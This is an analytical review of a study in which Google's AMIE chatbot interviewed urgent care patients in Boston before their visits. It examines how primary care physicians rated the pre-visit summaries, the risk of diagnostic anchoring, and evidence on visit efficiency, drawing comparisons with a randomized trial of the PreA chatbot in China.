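In a survey, PCPs rated how helpful and how harmful it was to prepare with AMIE's material, each on a five-point scale. They also marked how much they agreed with the statement "I trust the information from the AMIE conversation."

| Preparing with AMIE's material | Answers from the 44 PCP surveys |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 18 very helpful, 15 somewhat helpful, 7 neutral, 4 somewhat unhelpful, 0 very unhelpful |
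| Harm | 25 harmless, 5 somewhat harmless, 13 neutral, 1 somewhat harmful, 0 very harmful |
| Trust in the information | 10 strongly agree, 18 agree, 14 neutral, 1 disagree, 0 strongly disagree, 1 left blank |

PCPs most often chose the rating "very helpful," and favorable ratings outnumbered unfavorable ones by eight to one. In the remaining 11 visits, a quarter of the total, a PCP read the material but found it of little or no use.

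The form may have raised the ratings a little. The helpfulness question had a box next to it for reasons, with three examples of what a PCP might write, all favorable. They said that the information had helped the PCP ask narrower questions, had made the care more efficient, or had brought out something the PCP would otherwise have missed. These examples are unlikely to have changed a firm opinion, but they might have influenced a PCP who was wavering between "neutral" and "somewhat helpful."

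Brodeur and colleagues include the form's questions asking PCPs for their reasons, but not the PCPs' answers. Those answers could explain why the material was somewhat unhelpful in four visits. A summary can be unhelpful because it is inaccurate, too long or redundant, and each problem needs a different fix.

The detailed history in a summary is probably also more useful to a PCP meeting the patient for the first time than to one who has treated them for years. All the participants had a regular PCP at the practice, but for a prompt appointment they might see anyone with a free slot. The preprint does not separate visits with the patient's regular PCP from visits with someone else.

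The harm ratings are hard to interpret, though they look reassuring. "Harmless" means that something does no harm, so it is hard to say what a PCP meant by "somewhat harmless" or "neither harmful nor harmless." The 13 neutral answers could come from PCPs who saw no effect in either direction or from PCPs who were unsure. The form also didn't specify the kind of harm, so a PCP might have thought of danger to the patient or of lost time.

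PCPs could also report only the harm they noticed. In their interviews, the AI supervisors warned about diagnostic anchoring, in which a clinician settles on an early suggestion and gives too little weight to evidence that does not fit. A PCP who had anchored on one of AMIE's suggestions would not necessarily know it, and might remember the suggestion as helpful. AMIE's list lacked the final diagnosis in ten of the 98 cases, so PCPs sometimes faced this risk. Comparing their ratings for those ten visits with the rest would have been informative, but Brodeur and colleagues do not report it.

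Of the PCPs' 44 answers about trust, 28 (64%) were favorable. PCPs rated the material helpful in 33 visits, so in at least five visits they found it helpful without saying that they trusted it. The two ratings can differ because a clinician can use a history as a starting point and still check every important detail with the patient.

It is less clear what the PCPs were trusting. "The information from the AMIE conversation" could mean the patient's account of the symptoms, AMIE's possible diagnoses, or both, and a PCP could reasonably accept the account but doubt the diagnoses. The box where PCPs could give their reasons referred instead to "the AI summary".

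Before offering any diagnoses, AMIE summarized what it had understood and invited the patient to correct it. But AMIE wrote a separate summary for the PCP after the conversation ended, and the procedure had no step for the patient to check that version. The clinical evaluators didn't rate it either. PCPs' opinions are therefore the main evidence of the pre-visit summaries' quality, but a PCP who read only the summary could not have spotted an omission unless the patient happened to mention the missing detail.

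PCPs trusted AMIE more than patients did. Fewer than half of patients agreed that AMIE was honest and trustworthy. The two groups answered different questions, and PCPs were in a better position to answer theirs because they had already seen the patient and could compare what AMIE had recorded with what the patient told them.

### The missing and repeated surveys

The 33 favorable ratings give very different percentages depending on which visits are in the denominator.

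| Denominator | Visits | Very or somewhat helpful (33) | Very helpful (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP returned the survey and had read the material | 44 | 75% | 41% |
| PCP returned the survey | 60 | 55% | 30% |
| All visits in the analysis | 98 | 34% | 18% |

The 75% figure best measures how helpful the material was to PCPs who read it. The 55% figure is closer to how often it helped under the study's actual arrangements, because it counts unopened summaries as not helping. The 34% figure is a minimum, because it counts every visit without a survey as one in which the material did not help, and some of those visits surely did benefit.

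Even the 75% is uncertain, because it comes from only 44 surveys. If the surveys are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 61% to 85% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The same calculation for the single "somewhat harmful" rating gives an interval from below 1% to about 12%, so harm could be very rare, or PCPs could see some harm in one visit out of nine or ten.

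These intervals account for chance but not for the 38 missing surveys. PCPs returned far fewer surveys than patients did, perhaps partly because the form was a lot to complete between appointments. It required the patient's record number and a list of diagnoses, and had boxes for written explanations after most of the ratings. PCPs' opinions of AMIE may also have affected who responded. A PCP who had never opened the transcript had little to report, and one who had found it unremarkable had less reason to spend time on the form than one who was enthusiastic about it.

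In the returned surveys, PCPs had read the material before 73% of visits. If the same share held for the 38 visits with missing surveys, they would have read it before about 28 more, for a total of about 72.

- If the material helped in none of the 28, the overall figure would be 33 of 72, or 46%.
- If it helped in half of them, the figure would be 47 of 72, or 65%.
- If it helped in all of them, the figure would be 61 of 72, or 85%.

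Neither extreme is likely. If the PCPs who didn't return the survey were somewhat less impressed than those who did, the true figure would be closer to two thirds than to three quarters.

The 44 surveys also probably include many repeat responses from the same PCPs, because a few attending physicians saw most of the patients. An attending who likes a thorough history may rate AMIE as helpful every time, and six such ratings from one person are weaker evidence than six from different people.

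Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the number of surveys by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of surveys per PCP and ρ measures how similar one PCP's answers are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than answers from different PCPs) to 1 (identical). Brodeur and colleagues report neither m nor ρ. With invented but plausible values of 3 for m and 0.3 for ρ, the divisor would be 1.6, and the 44 surveys would carry only as much information as 27.5 independent ones. The confidence interval would then widen to roughly 56% to 87%.

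Knowing which PCP gave each rating would also help interpret the results. The four "somewhat unhelpful" ratings might come from four PCPs who each received a poor summary, which would mean that AMIE's output varied in quality. They could also come from a single PCP who dislikes this kind of preparation, in which case they would mostly reflect that physician's taste.

### Why some PCPs did not read the material

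Research staff had to email AMIE's material to PCPs because it wasn't in the practice's electronic health records. Patients could talk to AMIE as late as the day of the appointment, which left the staff very little time to send it.

Late delivery may not explain all 16 of the PCP surveys in which the material went unread. The form's only answer for unread material was that the PCP "did not have a chance to review" it, so a PCP who saw the email in time and decided not to open it would have had to choose that answer too. The form had a box for explaining why, but the preprint does not report the explanations.

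Some PCPs who did read the material found its timing inconvenient. AMIE's transcripts arrived outside the time clinicians at the practice set aside to prepare for appointments, so a PCP who read one on arrival had to review the same patient again when preparing for the day's visits. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that PCPs considered this inefficient. The complaint is more about the study's logistics than about AMIE, but the inconvenience may well have lowered some of the helpfulness ratings.

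Delivery was also incomplete when the patient saw a resident. An attending physician supervises the resident and oversees the final plan for each urgent care visit, but the researchers sent the transcript only to the resident because it was hard to predict which attending would be supervising on a given day. The attending learned what AMIE had found only if the resident passed it on.

In those visits, about a quarter of the total, the more experienced attending could not easily tell which parts of the resident's reasoning came from the patient, the resident or AMIE. The attending was the person most likely to notice if a resident had anchored on one of AMIE's suggestions, and having the transcript would have made that easier. The nurse practitioners received the material themselves and worked without direct oversight from an attending.

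Brodeur and colleagues reply that better integration would fix much of this. They expect faster delivery once software sends AMIE's conversations to PCPs automatically. They also think a clinic could adapt its workflow to give physicians time to prepare, and they cite research suggesting that physicians who have that time run more efficient visits and connect better with patients.

The reply is convincing about the delays. Putting the summary in the health record wouldn't require a better chatbot, and it would let PCPs read the summary in the time they already spend on the patient's other notes. Attendings could also open it as easily as residents.

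Integrating the summaries into the patient record would not guarantee that PCPs read them, though. A clinician with no spare time before an appointment would still have none, and an email from a colleague running a study may get more attention than another entry in a crowded record. The unread share could easily fall well below 27% in an integrated system, but the study did not test one.

### What PCPs thought of the quality

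The ten PCPs interviewed were those with the most participants. Since 11 attending physicians shared 62 patients, these ten must have been due to see at least 57 of the 100 patients. They probably also completed a large share of the 44 surveys, so the interviews add detail to the survey answers more than they provide independent evidence.

Interviewees compared AMIE's transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. American medical students usually begin spending most of their time with patients in their third year. They take long, careful histories and present them to a senior physician, who checks the important points and decides what matters. The interviewees therefore seem to have been praising AMIE's thoroughness rather than its judgment. This fits the survey, in which PCPs were somewhat more willing to call the material helpful than to say they trusted it.

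The AI supervisors thought more highly of AMIE than the PCPs did, describing it as a promising tool at the level of a resident. They credited it with taking a structured history, asking sensible follow-up questions and steering rambling accounts back to the clinically important details. They also generally agreed with its interpretation of a case. Their view may have been more favorable because they watched the conversation unfold and could appreciate how AMIE got its information, whereas PCPs had only the written result and needed to use it.

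PCPs also said that the pre-visit summary often contained more detail than the standard intake notes they get before an appointment. This is a practical benefit, because a PCP would otherwise have had those notes and the patient's medical record. Intake notes can be brief, however, so it may not be hard to provide more detail than they do.

Brodeur and colleagues write that the PCP interviews showed "a consistent pattern" and that PCPs agreed overall that AMIE was valuable. They report no criticism in the interview findings, and mention the complaint about reviewing patients twice only later, when they discuss how AMIE fitted into the clinic. As with the patients, they give no direct quotes or counts, so it is unclear how many of the ten PCPs were enthusiastic and how many had reservations.

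PCPs received both a transcript and a summary, but the survey results and interview findings also don't separate the two. A clinic setting up such a system would want to know whether PCPs need both.

A study of a different chatbot offers a little evidence. *PCP-Bot* (Ananda Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a voice-based assistant that interviews people in simulated primary care scenarios and writes a summary for the clinician. Clinicians rated the summaries favorably and tended to find longer ones more useful (a correlation of 0.39, so length accounted for about 15% of the variation in usefulness ratings). They tended to find the result less relevant when the patient had said more in the conversation (a correlation of −0.39). Both findings are tentative, because the p-values, between 0.03 and 0.04, imply a sample of only about 30.

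If the same applies to AMIE, PCPs would want a fairly detailed summary but would get less from conversations in which the patient wrote a lot. Older patients, whose chats often took longest, were underrepresented in the study, and a patient with a long medical history is harder to summarize than a healthy 30-year-old with a sore throat. PCPs might therefore view the summaries differently if AMIE interviewed a typical mix of the clinic's patients.

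### What a comparison group would add

The Boston PCPs found AMIE's material helpful, but they rated no other documents, so their answers don't show whether they would have found something simpler just as helpful. A short symptom questionnaire, filled in by the patient and delivered the same way, might also have received many "somewhat helpful" ratings.

An earlier simulation by Vedadi and colleagues (2025), as described by Brodeur and colleagues, compared AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and PCPs. Each took a history and passed it, with a differential diagnosis and a management plan, to an overseeing physician, without giving the patient any medical advice. The overseeing physician found AMIE's material more valuable than the clinicians'. But that material included AMIE's management plan, which the Boston researchers withheld from PCPs.

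*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of chatbots that interview patients, describes a trial in which researchers at two centers in China randomly assigned 2,138 patients who were about to see a specialist. Some of them first talked to a chatbot called PreA, which took their history and wrote a report for the specialist with suggested diagnoses and tests. Specialists judged these reports more helpful for the patient's care than the control reports.

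However, the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any competent history would have been more useful. A similar comparison in Boston would need a stronger control, because PCPs there already have intake notes and the medical record.

The Chinese trial gives better evidence of which part of a report physicians value. Of the 72 physicians who found PreA useful or very useful, 56 named the collection of the history among its most valuable features. The Boston PCPs' remarks about detail also suggest that physicians value the history. If the history is the main benefit, a clinic could leave the list of possible diagnoses out of the PCP's copy to reduce the risk of anchoring, and lose little by doing so.

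## Did the summaries change what happened in the visits?

PCPs thought AMIE may have changed what they did in 25 of the 44 visits for which they had read its material and returned a survey. In interviews, PCPs described spending less time taking the patient's history and more time discussing what to do. But the researchers did not observe or record the visits, so they have little evidence of which actions changed and cannot tell whether patients were better off.

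### What the PCPs answered

After each visit, Brodeur and colleagues asked the PCP whether having the AMIE chat before the appointment "may have changed your behaviour/actions in the in-person consultation." The preprint gives these answers:

| Answer | Surveys | Share of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 9 | 20% |
| Probably yes | 16 | 36% |
| Neither yes nor no | 10 | 23% |
| Probably no | 5 | 11% |
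| Definitely no | 3 | 7% |
| No answer | 1 | 2% |

The "yes" answers add up to 57% and the "no" answers to 18%. The result seems to have passed peer review, because Hits Radio's report on the Lancet paper also gives "more than half" of 44 cases. With so few surveys, the 95% confidence interval for the 57% is about 42% to 70%, and correcting for PCPs who answered several times would widen it.

The words "may have" make even a "definitely yes" hard to interpret, because the PCP might have meant that AMIE definitely changed the visit or only that it definitely could have.

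A PCP could also have answered "yes" because of very different changes, such as skipping a question the transcript had already answered or ordering a scan they would not otherwise have considered. The preprint leaves out the PCPs' written explanations, which would probably be the best evidence in the study on this question.

Without them, even the direction of the change is unclear. A good history could make a test unnecessary by pointing to an obvious cause. But the lists of possible diagnoses that AMIE showed PCPs were generally longer than the PCPs' own, and a PCP who reads a long list may order extra tests to rule things out. Brodeur and colleagues think that considering so many conditions helps explain why AMIE's management plans, which the PCPs never saw, scored lower on cost.

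A summary can help a PCP prepare for a visit without changing how the visit goes, so a "no" isn't necessarily a bad result. PCPs rated the material helpful in 33 visits, including at least eight in which they didn't say that it may have changed their behavior.

### How PCPs described the visits

The ten PCPs with the most study patients told interviewers that AMIE had shifted their visits from gathering information to verifying it. A PCP who has read a full history can check the important points instead of asking for the whole story, and the PCPs said this gave them more opportunity to explore the patient's concerns.

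PCPs also noticed that patients arrived with their thoughts and questions in order. They contrasted these patients with those who search for their symptoms online and bring in scraps of information that don't fit together or apply to them. Patients who had talked to AMIE seemed to understand their situation better and to be less anxious about it. The PCPs said they built rapport faster with these patients, made decisions with them more collaboratively, and could spend more of the visit on counseling and treatment.

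These accounts are plausible. The PCPs saw other urgent care patients during the same months, so they had a recent basis for comparison, and they describe roughly what one would expect if someone else had already taken a careful history.

But the benefit may not all be due to AMIE. Patients who volunteer for an extra conversation before an appointment are probably already better organized than average. In the survey before the chat, 55% said they were extremely confident filling out medical forms on their own. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have attracted people who were already highly engaged in their care.

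The debrief with the AI supervisor could also have left patients calmer and better prepared. A clinic that used AMIE without a debrief might see less of this benefit.

Not every patient was calmer. Hits Radio reported that a doctor rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer diagnosis, which made the patient anxious. This is most likely the single "somewhat harmful" rating in the preprint's PCP surveys. Patients could have had up to five days to worry about such a list before seeing their PCP.

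### What patients said about their visits

Patients told interviewers that AMIE had helped them communicate with their PCP, for instance by giving the PCP a record of the conversation, and that it had increased trust. Schaekermann went further in Google's headline about the Lancet paper, suggesting that AI could improve relationships between patients and physicians. The preprint's evidence for this comes almost entirely from the interviews with patients and the ten PCPs.

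Interviewers asked the 20 patients about the visit only if it had already taken place, and the researchers had moved the later interviews to straight after the chat. Brodeur and colleagues do not say how many patients were interviewed after their visit, so the favorable accounts could come from most of the group or from a few.

After the visit, 88 of the 98 patients returned a survey rating how much they agreed that the PCP appeared well prepared, asked thoughtful questions suited to their symptoms, and did not make them repeat information unnecessarily. Brodeur and colleagues do not report these answers either, though the high response rate should have made them firmer evidence. Patients are well placed to judge all of this, and many had seen clinicians at the same practice before.

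*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a randomized trial of the Chinese chatbot PreA that found a similar benefit with a proper comparison group. Among the 2,069 participants analyzed, those who used PreA without help from staff rated the ease of communicating with the specialist at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for those who did not use it. They also found the physician more attentive. This makes the Boston patients' accounts more believable. The effect in Boston may well be smaller, though, because PCPs there have much more information without a chatbot than the specialists in the PreA control group did.

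### Anchoring and over-reliance

The AI supervisors thought that AMIE's material could also make a visit worse, because PCPs might anchor on one of its suggestions and patients or clinicians might rely on AMIE too much. These risks were hypothetical. No supervisor was the PCP for a patient they had supervised, so they did not see how PCPs used the material from the chats they had watched.

AMIE's accuracy gives some idea of how often a PCP could have anchored on the wrong condition. A PCP who always accepted the first suggestion on the list would have been wrong in 43 of 98 cases (44%). In 18 of those cases the final diagnosis was second or third on the list, and in 15 it was fourth to seventh. PCPs presumably didn't do this, since they talked to the patient and could do an examination, but they would have had little warning of which lists to distrust. Brodeur and colleagues analyzed AMIE's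 hidden reasoning and found that its confidence grew during a conversation whether or not it was on the right track.

The history itself can mislead a PCP too. AMIE chose its questions partly to test its working diagnoses. If those were wrong, it might have asked many questions about them and few about the real cause, and the transcript would still look thorough. The change PCPs welcomed most was verifying a history instead of taking one from scratch, but a PCP who only verifies could miss omissions that taking a new history might reveal.

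Over-reliance can also let plain factual errors through. For example, AMIE gave the wrong date for one patient's operation. The supervisor probably corrected it aloud on the video call, but the transcript that went to the PCP still contained the mistake. A PCP who checked the date with the patient would have caught it immediately.

Anchoring could affect even PCPs who never opened the email, because patients had also seen the list of possible diagnoses. A patient who has read that the problem is probably acid reflux may mention the heartburn first and forget about the breathlessness on the stairs. PCPs liked patients' coherent stories, but patients can make a story more coherent by leaving out details that don't fit.

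### Whether the study could detect these effects

The study was not set up to detect anchoring. PCPs listed their own possible diagnoses in the survey after the visit, when they had already read AMIE's list and seen the patient. To see whether the list had influenced them, the researchers would have needed to ask PCPs what they thought before they read it. That would have been simple enough, but writing down an opinion first might itself make a PCP less likely to anchor.

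The clinical evaluators judged the PCPs' and AMIE's lists of diagnoses equally good in 67 of 98 cases, preferred the PCP's in 18 and AMIE's in 13. This comparison doesn't show whether the summaries changed the PCPs' diagnoses, because two competent clinicians will often agree whether they assess the same patient separately or one copies from the other. Brodeur and colleagues treat the PCPs' access to AMIE's material as an advantage, but it could have been a disadvantage whenever AMIE was wrong.

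Anchoring might also have made AMIE look more accurate than it was. The three internists who settled on each final diagnosis did not see AMIE's output, but they worked from medical records that the PCPs had helped write, and many of the PCPs had seen AMIE's output. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. If AMIE suggested a muscle strain, the PCP accepted this and wrote it in the record, and the pain went away by itself, the internists would probably have settled on a muscle strain too. AMIE's suggestion would then have counted as correct, whatever the real cause was.

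AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in the cases without a confirming test, as one would expect if this had happened. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and it could also simply be that conditions easy enough to diagnose without a test are easier for a chatbot too.

The researchers could have roughly checked for anchoring by comparing PCPs who had read the material with those who had not. If readers shared AMIE's wrong first suggestions much more often, that would suggest anchoring. But at the study's overall error rate, the first suggestion would have been wrong in only about 19 of the 44 visits with readers and 7 of the 16 without, so the comparison could have detected only a very large difference.

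### One visit with and without the summary

An invented case shows what researchers would have to record. A 58-year-old woman books a visit for a six-week dry cough. Two months ago, another clinician prescribed lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that gives some people a persistent cough. AMIE asks about her medication and puts a side effect of lisinopril first on its list of possible causes.

| | Without the summary | With the summary | Where a difference would show |
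|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | The PCP asks about fever, smoking and recent colds, and doesn't ask when she started the drug | The PCP confirms when she started the drug, then asks about other symptoms | Recording of the visit |
| Tests ordered | Chest X-ray | None for now | Orders in the health record |
| Diagnosis reached | Cough after a viral infection | Side effect of lisinopril | PCP's note |
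| Treatment | Cough medicine | A different blood pressure drug | Prescriptions in the health record |
| Result | She comes back a month later, still coughing | The cough fades within a few weeks | Later notes, or a call to the patient |

In this version, the woman avoids an X-ray and a month of coughing because of the summary. Suppose instead that she has an early lung tumor and the drug has nothing to do with her cough. The PCP reads the same summary, asks the same questions, changes the drug and skips the X-ray. The records from the day of the visit are the same, and in both versions the PCP could truthfully tell the researchers that AMIE had "definitely" changed the visit.

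The two could be told apart only from the later records, and perhaps not for some time. A cough from lisinopril can take up to three months to clear, so a patient who knew this might not have returned by the researchers' eight-week review.

The Boston researchers already had access to much of the data needed for the table. They took each PCP's diagnoses and management plan from the health record, which would normally include the orders and prescriptions too. They had no recordings of the visits and, most importantly, no data for the column for visits without the summary.

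The practice's other urgent care visits, about 1,350 during the study, could have provided a crude comparison. The researchers would have had to match patients by complaint, because the study had a different mix of complaints. For example, back and neck pain made up 12% of the study's cases but 5% of urgent care visits overall, and skin problems made up 13% compared with 7%. Matching would not remove the difference between study volunteers and other patients.

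Random assignment would show whether the summaries changed the visits, ideally with three groups. One group would have their appointments as usual, one would talk to AMIE without the PCP seeing the material, and one would talk to AMIE and have the material sent to the PCP. Comparing the last two groups would isolate the effect of what the PCP read. Comparing the first two would show how much patients gain from organizing their thoughts beforehand, which a clinic might be able to help them do with something much simpler than AMIE.

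*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, another AMIE study, randomly assigned whether general cardiologists had AMIE's help in assessing real cases from a center for inherited heart disease. Those with help could read AMIE's report and ask it questions. Subspecialists then judged the assessments without knowing which ones AMIE had influenced. This design can show whether AMIE changes physicians' conclusions and whether it improves them. But the cardiologists worked from test results and clinical notes without meeting the patients, so the study could not show whether a physician who has read AMIE's output listens better or builds rapport faster.

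## Did the interviews make visits shorter or more efficient?

It is unknown whether AMIE made visits shorter. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues report no visit lengths, and none of their outcomes measured time. They do not seem to have planned to measure it. The summary in the study's public registration (NCT06911398), reproduced in Tundra Space's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, covers the views of patients and PCPs, safety, and the quality of AMIE's conversations, diagnoses and plans. Live Well News gives no figure for time in its list of the Lancet paper's main results.

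The researchers came closest to measuring visit length or efficiency by asking patients, in a survey after the appointment, how much they agreed that the visit was more efficient than it would have been without AI.

Patients' answers appear to be unpublished, as do their other ratings of the visit. The preprint's appendix has a table of the PCPs' answers but none of the patients'. This is odd because Brodeur and colleagues describe the survey as a measure of "perceptions of visit efficiency" and count patients' experience surveys among the study's primary outcomes.

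If most patients agreed that the visit was more efficient, the result would still be hard to interpret. They would have had to imagine the same visit without AMIE, and some may have counted the time they spent typing while others did not. The survey's statement about having to repeat information is easier to interpret, since patients know whether they had to say something twice. But a PCP who uses the transcript well will still check the important details, and a patient might reasonably call that repetition.

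The researchers could learn more from these answers by comparing visits where the PCP had read AMIE's material with visits where the PCP had not. If patients in both groups found their visits equally efficient, the summaries probably contributed little to that efficiency. This comparison would require no new data, but PCPs reported not reading the material for only 16 visits, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

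The PCPs' own form had no question about time, but in interviews they said that AMIE streamlined care and left more of the visit for counseling. The AI supervisors thought that taking and summarizing the history beforehand could improve efficiency, but neither group estimated the effect in minutes.

### What "efficient" can mean

A claim that AMIE makes care more efficient could refer to any of three quantities:

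- **Minutes in the room:** how long the patient and the PCP spend together.
- **Total clinician time:** the visit plus everything else that clinicians do for it, such as reading the transcript and supervising the chat.
- **Work done per minute:** how much the patient and PCP get through in the time they have.

A visit can become more efficient without getting shorter. If a PCP uses the time saved on history-taking to explain the treatment properly, the visit is as long as before but more gets done. When interviewed, PCPs described roughly this.

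Total clinician time can rise even when the visit gets shorter. In a made-up example, a PCP normally spends two minutes preparing for a patient with knee pain and 20 minutes seeing her. With AMIE's material, the PCP spends five minutes preparing and 16 on the visit, which saves one minute. But the chat takes 20 minutes, and a supervising physician also spends five minutes on setup and five on the debrief.

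| Clinician time in minutes | Usual visit | AMIE with live supervision | AMIE without live supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP prepares | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| PCP sees the patient | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Supervisor helps with setup and watches the chat | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Supervisor debriefs the patient | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **22** | **51** | **21** |

The visit is 20% shorter, but total clinician time more than doubles. Without live supervision, the clinic would save one minute of clinician time per patient. But if the PCP read the transcript when it arrived and again before the appointment, as some of the Boston PCPs complained of having to do, the total would be 24 minutes, two more than for a usual visit.

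AMIE saves clinician time only if it shortens the visit by more than the extra reading and supervision time combined. In the example, the visit is four minutes shorter and reading takes three minutes, which leaves one minute per patient for supervision. If supervising a chat takes 30 minutes, the clinic could supervise at most one chat in 30 before it started to lose time.

The patient spends more time too. Her time with the PCP is four minutes shorter, but the chat, setup and debrief take half an hour. She can do this at home, and she may not mind if it makes the visit go better. Still, part of the clinic's apparent saving comes from moving work to the patient.

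It would be unfair to count the time physicians spent supervising against AMIE as a product. Brodeur and colleagues needed a physician to watch every chat because no one had tried the system on real patients before, and they acknowledge that this was "resource intensive." A clinic that used AMIE routinely would presumably look for a form of supervision that took less time. Brodeur and colleagues mention other health chatbots that are supervised differently. Clinicians review the transcripts of some, and for one called Mo, from Alan Health, a physician has to rate every reply within 15 minutes. These arrangements also take clinicians' time, though probably less than watching a patient type.

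Any estimate of the clinician time AMIE saves has to count the time spent supervising it, because the study's safety record comes from chats that a physician watched. How much supervision AMIE needs is still an open question, and the answer could determine whether it saves clinicians any time.

### How long the chats took

Brodeur and colleagues don't report how many minutes the chats lasted. They analyzed AMIE's reasoning turn by turn, so they presumably have logs they could use to calculate this. They interviewed supervisors about how burdensome the supervision was, but the preprint doesn't estimate the hours involved. Supervisors probably also spent time on some of the 14 chats that patients began but that didn't count as completed.

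An average chat length from this study would need careful interpretation. Some early chats took longer because AMIE replied slowly before the switch to a faster model, so a current version would probably need less time. But supervisors said that chats with older patients often took long, and the study had relatively few older patients, so the average could well be longer if AMIE interviewed everyone.

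A voice version, like the one Google announced in August 2026, might help the older patients whom supervisors saw typing slowly. To handle their long medication lists, AMIE would need access to health records. It had none, so patients had to type out drugs that the practice would normally have had on file. With access, AMIE could show the list and ask what had changed.

AMIE may save the most visit time for patients with the longest chats, since a PCP would otherwise have to take the same long history. But those chats also produce the longest transcripts to read. Without times for the chat, the reading and the visit, we can't tell which effect is larger.

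### A randomized trial that did measure time

The best evidence on visit length comes from the Chinese trial of the chatbot PreA, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). From February to April 2025, the researchers recruited patients who were about to see one of 111 specialists in 24 disciplines, approaching them in the waiting rooms of two hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned 712 patients to use PreA alone, 713 to use it with help from staff, and 713 to see the specialist without it.

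PreA ran on a small OpenAI model and asked its questions on the patient's phone. Patients could speak or type, and relatives could answer for them. More than a fifth of the participants were care partners. The specialist looked at PreA's report on the phone just before the consultation. In the control group, the report contained only the patient's age and sex.

Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it, a reduction of 28.7% (95% confidence interval, 22.7% to 34.8%). These figures exclude the time the specialist spent reading because Tao and colleagues timed consultations from the start of the conversation. They measured reading time separately, so readers can calculate the total.

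| Average minutes per patient | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient chats with PreA | 3.51 | 0 |
| Specialist reads the report | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Specialist and patient talk | 3.14 | 4.41 |
| **Specialist's total** | **3.39** | **4.48** |
| **Patient's total** | **6.65** | **4.41** |

The reading time in the PreA column is an average over everyone who used PreA, with or without help. With reading time counted, specialists saved about 1.1 minutes per patient, or 24%. Patients spent about two minutes more, but they had to wait for the specialist anyway, typically about half an hour.

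Help from staff made almost no difference to the length of chats or consultations. Patients who had help chatted for 3.48 minutes, and their consultations lasted 3.17 minutes. So it seems a history-taking chatbot can save physicians' time without anyone sitting beside the patient, at least when it runs on a phone and needs no screen sharing.

Specialists knew which patients had used PreA because the control reports were nearly empty. Those who believed in the chatbot may have hurried a little more with its users. This seems unlikely to explain the whole reduction, but it could explain some of it.

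Tao and colleagues also found that specialists in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for specialists who did not take part. The researchers matched 80 pairs of physicians on characteristics such as specialty, seniority and type of shift, but did not randomly assign them to take part, so those who joined the trial may already have been faster.

A rough calculation suggests that PreA does not account for the whole difference of almost four patients per shift. About 1,380 patients used PreA, or 12 to 13 per specialist. At 1.1 minutes saved per patient, a specialist who saw all of them in one shift would have saved about 14 minutes, enough for three more consultations of just over four minutes each. The saving per shift would be smaller if the specialist saw them over several shifts.

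At the end of their shifts, 60 of the 111 specialists (54%) said that PreA reduced their workload. This is a fairly modest share, given that PreA shortened consultations by more than a quarter. Some specialists may not have noticed saving about a minute per patient, or they may have used the time to see more people and been just as tired.

### Whether the shorter consultations were worse

Tao and colleagues checked the specialists' notes for signs that physicians were shortening consultations by doing less. They trained a classifier to distinguish notes on patients who had used PreA from notes on those who had not, and it did no better than chance. They also found no significant difference in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments the specialists recorded.

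Tao and colleagues consider the similarity between the two sets of notes compelling evidence that specialists did not just adopt PreA's suggestions. It does suggest that specialists were not cutting out whole parts of the consultation. But many of the notes were sparse. In roughly a quarter of cases, the specialist had written nothing to compare with PreA's report. Sparse notes can look alike even if the consultations were different. The trial also did not measure whether patients got better.

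Specialists in the trial also valued more than the history. Of the 72 who found PreA useful, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among the most valuable features, and 56 named the history. Leaving the diagnoses out of the PCP's copy to limit anchoring might therefore reduce the time savings.

### How far the trial applies to Boston

Brodeur and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that chatbots can make consultations more efficient. The trial shows that this is possible, but the effect would probably not be the same size at a clinic like Healthcare Associates. Tao and colleagues warn that the time savings may depend on the trial's setting, which had many patients and limited resources.

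The consultations in China were very short, so it is unclear how much time a chatbot would save in longer visits. If it saves a fixed 1.27 minutes, a 20-minute visit becomes about 6% shorter. If it saves 28.7% of any visit, the same visit becomes almost six minutes shorter. The fixed figure may be too low, because a PCP who takes a longer history has more time to save. The percentage is probably too high, because a longer visit also includes more work that a chatbot cannot do, such as a proper physical examination.

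The Boston PCPs also had intake notes and the medical record, so AMIE could save them time only on the parts of the history that these sources did not cover.

PreA's reports were also quicker to use. The developers had designed PreA for hurried clinics, so its chats had only about nine turns and specialists read the reports in about 15 seconds. A Boston PCP received AMIE's summary and a full transcript, which would take minutes to read properly. The specialists also had PreA's report at hand when they needed it, while AMIE's material reached PCPs by email, sometimes too late.

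These differences suggest that AMIE would shorten visits by a smaller percentage than PreA did, and that PCPs would spend more of the time saved on reading. A clinic could improve its chances of saving time by sending PCPs a half-page summary and making the transcript available to those who want to check something.

### Google's randomized study in virtual care

Google has announced a study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, that could answer this question for American patients. According to Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, the researchers plan to recruit consenting patients across the country and compare Google's conversational AI with standard clinical practice in virtual care.

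Google does not seem to have published any results or updates since Schaekermann and Chen announced the study on February 3, 2026, when it still needed approval from an ethics board. They gave no sample size or specific outcomes, and said only that the study would examine the AI's capabilities and limitations in managing patient interactions. They did list "giving physicians back time with their patients" among the technology's potential benefits.

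The length of a call should be fairly easy to measure, because a video platform can log when the clinician and patient join and leave. It will be harder to count the clinician's work outside the call, including any supervision of the AI, and the follow-up visits of patients whose problem the first call did not solve. The AI may also do more in this study than take a history before the appointment. If it handles a larger part of the consultation, a shorter call with the clinician would be weak evidence that pre-visit interviews like those in Boston save time.

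## How reliable are these reactions, and did the October 2026 coverage report them fairly?

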